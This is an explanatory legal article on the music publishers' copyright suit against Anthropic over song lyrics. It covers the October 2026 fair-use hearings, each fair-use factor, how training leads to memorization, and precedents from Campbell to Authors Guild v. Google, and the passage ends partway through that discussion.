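# Anthropic's fair-use defense for training Claude on song lyrics, argued in October 2026

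## The lawsuit, the four fair-use factors and how lyrics reach Claude

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At a hearing in San Jose, California, on 21 October 2026, Anthropic's lawyer Sonal Mehta asked Judge Eumi Lee to find that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, and it requires copies of existing text. Mehta called the training transformative because it leads to new content. Matt Oppenheim, for the publishers, answered that Claude can write lyrics that compete with human songwriters' work. Lee did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She appears not to have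 ruled on fair use by early December either.

### The case since 2023

The plaintiffs are music publishing companies of Universal, Concord and ABKCO. They deal in songs rather than recordings. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they describe their business as developing songwriters, licensing their work and distributing the royalties. They sued in Nashville in October 2023, and the case moved to the federal court for Northern California in 2024. The case covers the lyrics of 499 songs, called the works in suit, including songs by Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones.

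The money at stake in this suit is modest by the standards of the industry. A copyright owner can choose statutory damages instead of proving its losses, and Congress capped those at $150,000 for each work willfully infringed. At that rate 499 works come to about $75 million, against a company whose value the publishers put at $380 billion. The same publishers filed a much larger suit in January 2026, over more than 20,000 works, in which they seek more than $3 billion. By September Anthropic faced five music-copyright suits in all, as Fortune (2026) counted them. (On 4 November a judge dismissed claims in the larger suit but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That order does not decide anything about the 499 songs.)

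The publishers first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until judgment, to bar Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. Judge Lee refused on 25 March 2025. She found that they had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later remedy, Music Business Worldwide reported. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) quoted her as calling the scope of the request "elusive and poorly defined", since the publishers could not explain how many songs it would cover. The ruling did not decide whether the training was lawful. In January 2025 the court had already approved an agreement between the two sides that Anthropic would maintain guardrails, its measures to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text, according to Music Business Worldwide (2026).

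Besides direct infringement, the publishers accused Anthropic of contributory and vicarious infringement, which would make it responsible for what its users do. Contributory infringement is, roughly, knowingly helping someone else to infringe. Vicarious infringement is profiting from someone else's infringement while having the power to stop it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Judge Lee dismissed both claims in March 2025, along with a claim that Anthropic had removed copyright notices from lyrics, but let the publishers try again.

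On 6 October 2025, Judge Lee denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss and let all three claims stand. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a guardrail caught a user asking for their lyrics, and Lee held that this would amount to actual knowledge of specific infringements, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. A judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so Lee had not found that any of this happened.

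Six months later, on 20 April 2026, the publishers gave up the two claims about users. Anthropic's main brief was due the same day. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) bars them from bringing those claims again. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows the AI copyright suits, called the timing "stunning" and guessed that the publishers dropped the claims because the Supreme Court had just clarified the law of contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony*. But the blog also pointed out that *Cox* was almost four weeks old by then. Only direct infringement and the claim about copyright notices remain, so to win on Claude's output the publishers must now show that Anthropic itself does the copying when a user types a prompt.

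Fair use came before Judge Lee in four briefs:

- On 23 March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed all 499 works, in training and in output, and that fair use excused neither.
- On 20 April Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling. It argued that it had trained on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, and that the person who prompts Claude is the one who makes any copy that comes out, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also asked for judgment on the claims that the publishers were dropping.
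- On 17 August the publishers replied that a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no justification for copying them, as summarized in PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).
- On 8 September Anthropic answered that a general-purpose model needs essentially all the public text on the internet and that lyrics came in as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

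Trade groups for music, books and news filed briefs supporting the publishers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, several technology associations and a group of copyright professors filed briefs supporting Anthropic. This list comes from Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), whose author discloses taking part in one of the professors' briefs.

Judge Lee had planned to hear the motions on 15 July. She then paused this case and newer related cases for 90 days, partly because of the dropped claims, and the hearing moved to 21 October. In 2025, two federal judges in California had decided similar cases about books, each within two months of the hearing. Based on those cases, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) estimated that a decision would come around 21 December at the earliest and could easily be delayed into 2027.

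### What each side has to prove

US law recognizes two copyrights in a recorded song. One covers the composition, which includes both the words and the music, and the other covers the particular recording. Publishers handle the composition copyright. A web page of lyrics therefore copies a protected work even if it has no audio, and the fact that anyone can read the page for free doesn't give them permission to copy it. This is why lyric services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch pay publishers for licenses.

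This case involves four of a copyright owner's exclusive rights: to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies and display it publicly. Someone who does any of these without permission infringes directly. To prove direct infringement, the publishers must show that they own valid copyrights and that Anthropic copied protected expression. They do not have to show bad intent, but courts do require volitional conduct, which means that the direct infringer must be the one who causes the copying. Merely running a system that others use to copy is not enough. The standard example is a shop owner who lets customers use a photocopier.

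Little about training is in dispute at this first step. According to the publishers' filing, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), Anthropic admits that it trained at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of the works, and it does not deny that the publishers' works are in Claude's training data. It never sought a license from them. So if fair use fails, Anthropic probably loses on training. Claude's output is more disputed, because Anthropic also denies that it is the one doing the copying there.

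Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can grant when no important fact is genuinely disputed and the law favors the side asking. Each side says the undisputed facts favor it, but that doesn't mean they agree on the facts. Judge Lee can grant one motion, grant part of one, or deny both and hold a trial.

Fair use is an affirmative defense: the defendant argues that even if it copied, the law excuses the copying. A party who claims an exception normally has to prove that it qualifies, so Anthropic has the burden of proof and would normally lose a point on which the evidence is thin. The federal appeals court that covers California said flatly in 2020 that the defendant bears this burden, in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, a decision that Concord Music Group and the other publishers rely on. In practice, the rule helps copyright owners less than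 it seems to. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, one of the 2025 book cases, the authors lost because they had brought too little evidence of harm to their market.

### The four factors

Congress wrote fair use into section 107 of the Copyright Act. It lists examples of purposes that can qualify, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, but none qualifies automatically, and other purposes can qualify too. The section then lists four factors that a court must consider.

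1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. What did the copier do with the work, and how does that differ from what the work was for? A use with a further purpose or a different character is called transformative, and it favors fair use.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative writing gets stronger protection than a table of facts. Lyrics are creative writing, so this factor starts out on the publishers' side.
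3. How much of the work the copier took, measured against the whole. The publishers say that Anthropic took all or nearly all of each lyric. Taking everything does not rule out fair use if the purpose calls for it.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The fourth factor covers several kinds of harm. The simplest is substitution, where people use the copy in place of the original. For example, a fan who gets the words from Claude may not visit a licensed lyrics site. Another is the loss of fees for licenses to train AI models on the works. The publishers also claim market dilution, arguing that masses of machine-made songs crowd out human ones even when they copy nobody in particular. Courts have long experience with substitution, while dilution is a new and much more contested theory.

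Judges weigh the four factors together in light of copyright's purpose, rather than counting how many favor each side. The first and fourth tend to carry the most weight, and they overlap because a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is the most likely to take its customers.

### *Campbell*, *Warhol* and the meaning of "transformative"

The modern test for the first factor comes from a dispute between the music publisher Acuff-Rose and the rap group 2 Live Crew. The group wanted to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Acuff-Rose refused permission, and the group released its version anyway in 1989. The parody kept the song's opening line and bass riff but replaced Orbison's wistful courtship with crude jokes. The record had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, in large part because the parody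 was commercial.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). It told judges to ask whether the new work merely replaces the original or is transformative, meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, "altering the first with new expression, meaning, or message". A parody can be fair use because it has to borrow from its target to make fun of it. Someone who borrows a song to mock something else, or to avoid the work of writing a new one, has a weaker claim to fair use.

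The Court also gave commercial purpose less weight. Selling the new work counts against the copier but does not create a presumption of unfairness, and it counts less the more transformative the work is.

2 Live Crew did not win outright. The group had offered no evidence about how its record affected the market for a non-parody rap version of the song. Because the group had the burden of proof, the Court held that it could not get summary judgment without that evidence and sent the case back. Anthropic is now asking for summary judgment on the same defense, so a gap in its own market evidence could prevent it from getting summary judgment too.

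Over the following decades, many courts read "new meaning or message" generously. It was often sufficient for an artist to change a picture's look and feel enough to give it a different meaning.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) ended this. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist work from it, for one use only. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and then, without asking her, made 15 more works from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, put one of them, an orange silkscreen, on the cover of a commemorative issue. It paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 and Goldsmith nothing.

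The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that new meaning was not enough and that the first factor depended on what the copy was used for. Goldsmith licensed photographs of Prince to magazines for stories about him, and the foundation had licensed its picture to a magazine for one such story. The purposes were substantially the same and the use was commercial, so the first factor favored Goldsmith. The Court reasoned that if new meaning were enough by itself, copyright owners would lose most of their right to control adaptations, since nearly every film of a novel adds new meaning.

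After *Warhol*, whether a use is transformative is a matter of degree, and the judge weighs how much its purpose differs from the original's against its commercial nature. If the purposes are the same or very similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably go against fair use "absent some other justification for copying". The test is also objective, so what the copier did with the work counts for more than its stated intent.

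Concord Music Group and the other publishers call *Warhol* "a sea change", which is an advocate's phrase for a decision that the majority presented as an application of *Campbell*. 2 Live Crew's parody would still pass, because it needed Orbison's song in particular. But the decision makes fair use harder to establish for a defendant that, like Anthropic, copies a work without commenting on it. Anthropic therefore needs either a purpose that really differs from the songwriters' or some other good reason to copy.

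The *Warhol* ruling was narrow in a way that suits Anthropic. The Court ruled only on the license to Condé Nast, not on whether Warhol had infringed by making the pictures, and it said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. So a great deal depends on how one describes the use. Anthropic's April motion, quoted in MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Anthropic In Copyright Battle With Music Publishers*, contrasts the musicians' artistic expression with the company's aim of helping Claude "understand human language". That description makes training look very different from songwriting. But if the use is described as building a product that hands out lyrics, it resembles the business of a lyrics site.

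### From a lyrics page to a model

To judge between those descriptions it helps to know what physically happens to the text.

Companies first collect text using web crawlers, programs that visit pages one after another and download their text to the company's servers. They also use collections that others have gathered. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers say that Anthropic did both, and that its sources included Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and The Pile, a compilation of text datasets. Both sources are known to contain unauthorized copies of lyrics. The first copy, in the legal sense, exists as soon as a page is saved on the server.

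Software then cleans each web page by stripping away menus and advertisements to leave the main text. The surviving claim about copyright notices concerns this step. The publishers allege that Anthropic's co-founders picked a tool called Newspaper because it was better at removing ownership information, Music Business Worldwide reported. Anthropic answers that the publishers have not shown that any such information was removed.

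The company then makes more copies as developers select and combine texts into training sets. In *Order on Fair Use*, the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic copied books from a central library into various "data mixes" and used these to train its models. One source text can end up in several mixes, for several models.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. At every position in the sequence, the model produces a probability for each token that might come next. In the public-domain line "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", an untrained model that has reached "little" spreads the probability over tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a partly trained model gives "star" a probability *p* of 0.2. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, here about 1.6. The training program then works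 out how to change each of the model's internal numbers to reduce that error, and changes them all by a tiny amount. If the probability of "star" later reaches 0.9, the error has fallen to about 0.1. Training repeats this step across hundreds of billions of words.

Training produces a very large set of numbers. Nobody can open it and find a page of lyrics, and most of what the numbers capture is general, such as grammar, facts and the way choruses tend to rhyme. But training rewards the model for predicting the exact next word. A sentence that appears only once on the web leaves little trace in the numbers. The lyrics of a hit song may appear on dozens of sites, and each repetition pushes the numbers in the same direction, so memorizing the lyrics becomes the easiest way to predict them.

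A modest increase in the probability a model assigns to each correct token can turn it from one that writes in the general manner of a song into one that recites it. Suppose a lyric is 200 tokens long and the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the correct next token always has a probability of 0.9, the chance of reproducing the whole lyric without an error is 0.9 to the power of 200, which is less than one in a billion. At 0.99 the chance is about 13%, and at 0.999 it is about 82%. These numbers are illustrative, and real systems often favor the most likely token, which makes recitation even easier.

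Anthropic's staff knew about memorization. Music Business Worldwide reported that the publishers cite an internal memo from August 2023 that describes how models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". The memo is good evidence that memorization happens, but weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted it to happen with lyrics, since a model trained purely to learn language would memorize popular texts too.

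After this main stage, developers finetune the model by training it further on example requests and on answers that human reviewers preferred. Finetuning shapes how the model responds to requests, including whether it recites lyrics or refuses.

### Four kinds of output

The parties keep failing to address each other's arguments about what Claude produces. At a second hearing, on 30 October, Judge Lee complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. That output falls into four categories.

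The publishers say their investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to the 499 works in the lawsuit and got verbatim or near-verbatim copies of all of them. Robert Leonard, a linguistics expert hired by the publishers, compared the texts and confirmed the overlap. According to PayAuthors' summary of Anthropic's brief, the company points out that many of the outputs the publishers complain of came from prompts by their own agents. That is a fair point about frequency, because the 499 copies show that Claude could reproduce the lyrics when asked but are little evidence of how often ordinary users asked. As evidence about ordinary users, the publishers cite Anthropic's own records of Claude reproducing lyrics for people who wanted a translation, guitar chords or help with homework.

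Derivative output mixes or alters recognizable lyrics, for example in a mash-up of two songs. It can infringe too, because the right to make adaptations belongs to the copyright owner. A fair-use defense of the output itself is most plausible for this kind of output, since an altered lyric might parody the original or comment on it. Judge Lee said on 21 October that mash-ups might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

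Synthetic lyrics are new lyrics that do not copy any particular song. Copyright protects a songwriter's words but not a style, a theme or the idea of a breakup ballad, so a synthetic lyric does not infringe by itself. The publishers cite synthetic lyrics as a harm caused by the training. Their example is an advertiser who gets a jingle from Claude instead of paying a songwriter on whose work Claude trained. If this counts as harm at all, it counts under the fourth factor, as a consequence of the copying that made Claude able to write lyrics.

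These three overlap. A user might ask for a new song about heartbreak and get one with two lines copied from an old song. The request was for synthetic lyrics, but the output is partly verbatim, and a court might well treat the whole song as derivative. The publishers say that requests for "new" content repeatedly returned existing lyrics.

Claude's other output includes computer code, business letters and summaries of drug research. Such work is presumably the great bulk of what a general-purpose model produces, and nobody claims that it infringes a song. It is part of the case because Anthropic relies on it to explain why it trained Claude. The publishers say it is irrelevant because Anthropic cannot link their lyrics in particular to any of it.

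## What was argued before Judge Lee in October 2026

Judge Lee held two hearings in October. The first, on Wednesday 21 October, lasted all day and dealt with the fair-use motions. The second, on Friday 30 October, was meant for motions about expert witnesses, but fair use came up again. Lee seemed receptive to Anthropic at the first hearing and irritated with it at the second.

The public knows about both days mostly from news reports that quote a phrase or two. Federal courts generally keep a transcript off their online system for 90 days after the court reporter files it, so the full exchanges will probably not be online before January 2027.

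### The hearing of 21 October

Mehta told Lee that the training was transformative because it leads to new content, and that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model, according to EconoTimes, which relayed a Reuters report.

Anthropic has the burden of proof, so in principle it can't win just by pointing out a weakness in the publishers' case. According to PayAuthors' summary of Anthropic's September brief, the company cited as evidence an expert analysis that found Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics, and a public statement by Universal that generative AI was not causing competitive harm to music publishing.

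Oppenheim answered that machine-written lyrics could crowd the market, and said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. The publishers had made a stronger claim in a March filing, quoted by Complete Music Update, that "this market harm is not hypothetical" because songs made "with tools like Claude" were already saturating streaming platforms. They also claimed that AI songs were topping the Billboard charts, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). But "tools like Claude" includes a lot of software that Anthropic doesn't make, which leaves the publishers' argument vulnerable to Mehta's demand for a specific harm.

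Lee pressed the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their own works is under threat.

In the publishers' example, an advertiser gets a jingle from Claude and a songwriter loses a job. But the lawsuit is about existing songs, and the advertiser may never have considered licensing one. A film director who wants a particular Rolling Stones song for a scene, on the other hand, won't accept a substitute from Claude. The most direct answer to Lee would be evidence of customers who would have paid for one of the existing songs but used a machine-written one instead. Without that evidence, the publishers could rely on market dilution, which doesn't require them to trace individual customers, but the judge would have to accept a good deal more.

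#### Mash-ups

Law360 reported that Lee "appeared open" to Anthropic's defense and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. This helps Anthropic because, even if Lee rejects its main argument about Claude's output (that users make the copies), it could still escape liability for some altered lyrics by showing that they are fair use.

However, a broad rule in favor of mash-ups would conflict with a precedent that binds her. *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, the 2020 decision that the publishers cite on the burden of proof, concerned a book that put *Star Trek* characters into Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and closely imitated many of its illustrations. The appeals court held that this mash-up was not fair use, in part because it did not parody or comment on the original. So a Claude mash-up that makes fun of one of its source songs has a decent chance of being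 fair use, while one that splices two hits together for amusement probably doesn't.

The remark also doesn't establish whether the training was lawful, because a model can produce a lawful mash-up even if its makers copied unlawfully, just as someone who stole a record can make a lawful parody.

#### How to "slice and dice" the case

Lee also wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. In their two motions, the parties ask for opposite and nearly all-or-nothing rulings, but she doesn't have to choose between them. If she doesn't grant everything a party asked for, she can declare particular facts settled and leave the rest for trial.

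The obvious way to divide the case is between training and output. Lee could, for example, find the training fair and send the output to trial. But Anthropic argued in its September brief that the publishers wrongly merge training and output into one use, so a judge who analyzes the two separately has already accepted part of Anthropic's case.

She could also treat word-for-word copies differently from mash-ups, or divide the case by date. Anthropic told the court that it strengthened its guardrails after learning of the publishers' allegations, MediaPost reported, and in its September brief it called the current ones "extremely effective". Even if that's true, it is weak evidence of what Claude did in 2023. A finding about today's Claude might matter for an order governing future conduct, but it would not excuse past copying.

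The claim about copyright notices is easier to separate because it rests on a different part of copyright law. Anthropic wants summary judgment on that claim too. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that on 17 September Anthropic told Lee about *Doe v. GitHub*, a decision issued the day before in which the appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims about an AI coding model. Lee could decide that *GitHub* does not dispose of the publishers' claim, because that claim concerns how web pages were cleaned before training, not what a finished model does.

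### The hearing of 30 October

PayAuthors listed the "remaining expert motions" for the second hearing without naming them. Such motions typically ask a judge to exclude an expert witness's opinion. The side offering the opinion has to show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, properly applied.

Anthropic relies on experts for its claims about guardrails and about interest in online lyrics, while the publishers rely on Robert Leonard's comparison of Claude's output with the original lyrics. It is not publicly clear whether any of these opinions were in dispute that day, but a motion for summary judgment can fail if the judge excludes an expert's opinion. If Lee excluded the analysis of interest in online lyrics, Anthropic would have less evidence that Claude isn't taking customers from lyrics sites.

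Law360 reported that Lee called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and expressed an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

Anthropic's defense can feel "slippery," likely because it treats output differently depending on what Claude has written. Anthropic cites Claude's ability to produce new writing as a reason the training is transformative. But when Claude recites an existing lyric, Anthropic answers that the user made the copy, and that output is a separate use from training anyway. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can build a useful product without making every copy that comes out of it. But a judge who asks what role output plays in the defense will get a different answer for each kind of output.

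The publishers have added to the confusion by complaining about recited lyrics, mash-ups and entirely new songs alike, although each kind of output is evidence of something different. The difference matters particularly for experts. Suppose one samples 1,000 conversations with Claude and finds that 50 involve lyrics. If 45 of those users wanted a new birthday song and five wanted the words to an existing hit, at most five of the conversations are evidence of verbatim copying. The other 45 matter only if the court accepts the market dilution argument. Reporting all 50 as "lyric requests" would overstate the evidence on both points. That may be why the categories came up at a hearing that was supposed to be about experts.

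### How much the remarks reveal

Lee apparently has not yet ruled on the fair-use motions, so her remarks at the hearing are the most recent evidence of her thinking. They do not consistently favor either side, and hearings do not reliably predict rulings, as the two book cases of 2025 show.

At a hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 22 May 2025, Judge William Alsup said he was inclined to find that Anthropic had broken the law by making its initial copies of pirated books but that its later uses were fair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic’s AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). He warned the lawyers, "Sometimes I say that and change my mind." A month later he ruled largely as he had indicated, finding that training on the books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not.

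At the hearing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, three weeks before Alsup's, Judge Vince Chhabria's doubts about the evidence predicted the result better than his opinion of the theory did. He told Meta's lawyers that he did not understand how it could be fair use to build a product able to produce endless competing works. But he also told the authors' side that they seemed to be asking him to speculate about harm to their books, and he later ruled for Meta because they lacked evidence.

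Two cases are a tiny sample, but if Lee's hearing works the same way, her question about demand matters more than either "mash-up" or "slippery". She was asking for a step missing from the publishers' evidence on one of the two fair-use factors that usually matter most. Her question was not a finding, though. Judges often put their hardest questions to the side they are thinking of ruling for, to test its argument.

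If anything, Lee's complaint on 30 October makes it more likely that she will split the case, ruling on training and holding a trial on at least some of the output, or ask for more briefing first. Summary judgment requires undisputed facts, and a judge who can't find out which outputs the parties are fighting about will struggle to say that the facts about output are undisputed. The complaint is not a sign that she has decided against Anthropic, since a slippery argument can still be right, and it gives little indication of how she would rule on training.

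Judge Lee's written views from before these hearings do little to show how she will rule. In March 2025, three months before Alsup and Chhabria ruled, she refused the publishers an injunction and called it "an open question" whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI*. She also objected that the publishers were "essentially asking the court to define the contours of a licensing market" before anyone had settled that question. Alsup's and Chhabria's decisions don't bind her. The judges in the dozens of similar pending cases will certainly read her decision, but it won't bind them.

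### The dismissal in the second suit

On 4 November, the court dismissed claims against both Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the publishers' larger suit, but left the publishers free to amend their complaint, Law360 reported. The dismissal was probably a smaller win than it looks, because the requests behind it were narrow. In August, Amodei had asked the court to dismiss a claim that he personally infringed through torrenting (downloading files over a peer-to-peer network). Anthropic had challenged only the claims about output and copyright notices, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Neither had asked the court to dismiss the claim that training on lyrics infringes, so the dismissal is poor evidence of how Lee will rule on fair use for the 499 songs.

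### Each side's position on the four factors

The table combines what the lawyers argued on 21 October with the positions in their briefs.

| Factor | Anthropic | The publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character of the use | Training is transformative, because it helps Claude understand language and leads to new content. | Anthropic copied lyrics to supply lyrics, and it had no particular need for theirs. |
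| 2. Nature of the work | Anthropic's main arguments rest on the other factors. | Lyrics are creative writing, which copyright protects strongly. |
| 3. Amount taken | A general-purpose model needs essentially all public text, and lyrics are a tiny fraction of it. | Anthropic took all or nearly all of each lyric. |
| 4. Effect on the market | The publishers have identified no specific harm from Claude or any other large language model. | Claude's output replaces licensed lyrics and crowds out human songwriters, and Anthropic paid nothing for a training license. |

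## Anthropic's case that training on lyrics is transformative

Anthropic argued the first fair-use factor in its April motion and again in its September reply. Songwriters write lyrics for people to sing, hear and read. Anthropic says it copied lyrics for a different purpose, to help Claude understand language and so "enable progress and productivity in science, business and education" (April motion, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Court Victory in AI Copyright Dispute Over Song Lyrics*, 2026).

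In a March 2025 brief in *Bartz*, the earlier case about books, Anthropic explained what it means by "understanding language". Training produces numbers that represent how strongly words and concepts are associated, so that "dog" is close to "puppy" and far from "smartphone". A line about a dog in a country song adjusts those numbers much as a line from a veterinary leaflet does, without an engineer having to read either. Anthropic also told the court that memorizing training text makes a model worse at generalizing, which is why it regards memorization as a defect. Treating memorization as a defect is sensible engineering and fits the stated purpose, but it doesn't show that Claude avoided memorizing lyrics, and the publishers have evidence that it memorized them.

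The second step is a comparison with people. Anthropic says Claude learns as "a human learns from reading and re-reading books, poems, stories, lyrics", taking in their themes, substance and style, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). If themes and style are all that Claude takes from a lyric, it takes only what any songwriter may take. ("Substance" is a less comfortable word for Anthropic, since a close paraphrase of a whole lyric can infringe.)

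Third, Anthropic points to what the training produced, a model that it says can "reason, explain, code and create", far beyond the texts it was trained on. In its *Bartz* brief, Anthropic reported that consumers used Claude most often for computer code and for business tasks such as drafting emails, and it gave examples like analyzing whale recordings and searching deposition transcripts. A tool for searching depositions has very little in common with a love song, so Anthropic can say that the result "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character", the Supreme Court's phrase from *Campbell*, as quoted in MLex's *Claude transforms music lyrics it learned from, Anthropic says in US case* (2026).

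After *Warhol*, adding "something new" isn't enough to make a use transformative, so Anthropic also needs a "further purpose". It has many, but its own list of what Claude can do ends with "create", and Claude can create song lyrics, the same kind of work at issue in the case.

Fourth, Anthropic says it did not seek lyrics out and that they make up a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered, according to PayAuthors. As a rough estimate, if a lyric averages 300 words, the 499 works total about 150,000 words, or 0.00003% of a 500-billion-word collection. Even if each lyric appeared on 100 websites and Anthropic kept every copy, the share would be 0.003%.

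The small share of lyrics in the training data is good evidence of Anthropic's purpose, since a company that mainly wanted to reproduce lyrics would have little reason to collect 500 billion other words. It's poor evidence of anything else. Courts compare the amount taken with the work it came from, and Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that a plagiarist gets no credit for the parts of his book that he didn't steal. Anthropic could also make the same argument against almost every copyright owner on the internet, because each one's work is a tiny share of the data.

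In September Anthropic added that supplying lyrics can't have been the purpose of training, because anyone can already read them online for free. This argument is persuasive about why Anthropic built Claude but less so about what Claude is used for, since people do ask chatbots for things they could find with a search engine.

The last step of the argument concerns the purpose of copyright. Anthropic called Claude "the kind of new idea" that the Copyright Act "not only allows, but encourages", and said that letting copyright owners veto it would ignore the Supreme Court's view that copyright exists mainly to serve the public. The publishers answer that copyright exists to encourage human creation, and that machine imitations will stifle it.

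In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, replied that courts have often excused copying that produced no new creative works, such as copying for search engines. It also compared Claude to Sony's home videotape recorder. Film studios sued over the recorder, lost in the Supreme Court in 1984, and then made a lot of money from video rentals. That history is a good reason not to panic about new technology, but the legal comparison is weaker. Sony sold a machine that its customers used to record, whereas Anthropic copied the lyrics to train Claude. The Sony case therefore helps Anthropic more with Claude's output than with its training.

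The public-benefit argument is also incomplete. The Supreme Court has long explained that copyright serves the public by letting authors earn money from their work, which encourages them to write more. Both sides can therefore claim to be defending the public, and a judge has to go back to how the copying worked to decide which is right.

### Older rulings on copying whole works

Courts have excused large-scale copying by technology companies several times. In a brief supporting Anthropic, law professors Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet rely mainly on *Sega v. Accolade*, *Authors Guild v. Google* and *Google v. Oracle* (Copyright Law Professors, 2026). These cases vary considerably in how closely they resemble training.

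#### *Sega v. Accolade* (1992)

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. Its engineers copied the programs from Sega's game cartridges, converted the code into a form that people could read, and studied it to learn what a cartridge needed to run on the console. Then they wrote their own games.

The federal appeals court that covers California held that the copying was fair. Copyright didn't protect the technical requirements Accolade was looking for, and Accolade had no other way to find them. The copies were "intermediate", meaning they were a step in Accolade's work and not part of what it sold. The copying led to more games for the public, which the court called the kind of "growth in creative expression" that copyright is supposed to promote.

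Sega v. Accolade is probably Anthropic's best precedent, and it binds Judge Lee. Accolade copied entire works for profit and used what it learned to make products that competed directly with the originals. Its win is very useful to Anthropic because it shows that copying can be fair use even when the copier competes with the copyright owner.

The same court went a little further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix repeatedly copied the basic software of Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The court accepted that Sony might lose some sales and still found the copying fair. It also declined to require Connectix to study the software by whichever method needed the fewest copies, which helps a company whose training process makes repeated copies.

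But a game program has a hidden functional part that a lyric lacks. Accolade copied the code to learn about the console and could then discard the code. Anthropic has to argue that the patterns Claude learns from lyrics are equally free to use. Individual patterns are, since nobody owns the fact that "night" often rhymes with "light", but enough patterns about one song together amount to the song itself. Accolade's finished games also contained almost none of Sega's code, while the publishers say they got Claude to reproduce all 499 works.

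Anthropic supported its fair-use defense in *Bartz* by telling the court that the authors did not contend that Claude would generate copies of their books, and that its use "does not show Plaintiffs' works to end-users". It can't make the first point against the music publishers, because they do contend that Claude generates copies of their lyrics. They also dispute the second.

#### *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015)

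Google scanned millions of library books in full, without permission, to build a searchable index. Users could search for a phrase to find which books contained it and, for many books, see a few short snippets around it. Researchers could also study the whole collection statistically, for example to see when a word came into use.

The federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use. Google had copied the books to provide information *about* them, which is a different purpose from reading them, and the snippets were too small and scattered to replace a book. The court acknowledged that Google might cost authors some sales, as when someone needs a single date and finds it in a snippet. It held that such losses didn't count when the user got a fact and not the author's expression.

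Training resembles this in scale and method, since both use software to process entire texts for statistical information. The decision isn't binding in California, but judges across the country cite it.

Google's limits on what users could see further weaken Anthropic's comparison. Google blocked part of every book from snippet view and turned snippets off entirely for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where one snippet might be all a reader wanted. The court counted these precautions in Google's favor. A lyric is about as long as a short poem, so lyrics are close to a category that Google excluded. Anthropic has guardrails, but the parties disagree about how well they worked and when.

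Claude also differs from Google's index because it writes its own text and doesn't need to refer readers to other works. Google's index is useful only if there are books for it to point to, and it leads some readers to buy them.

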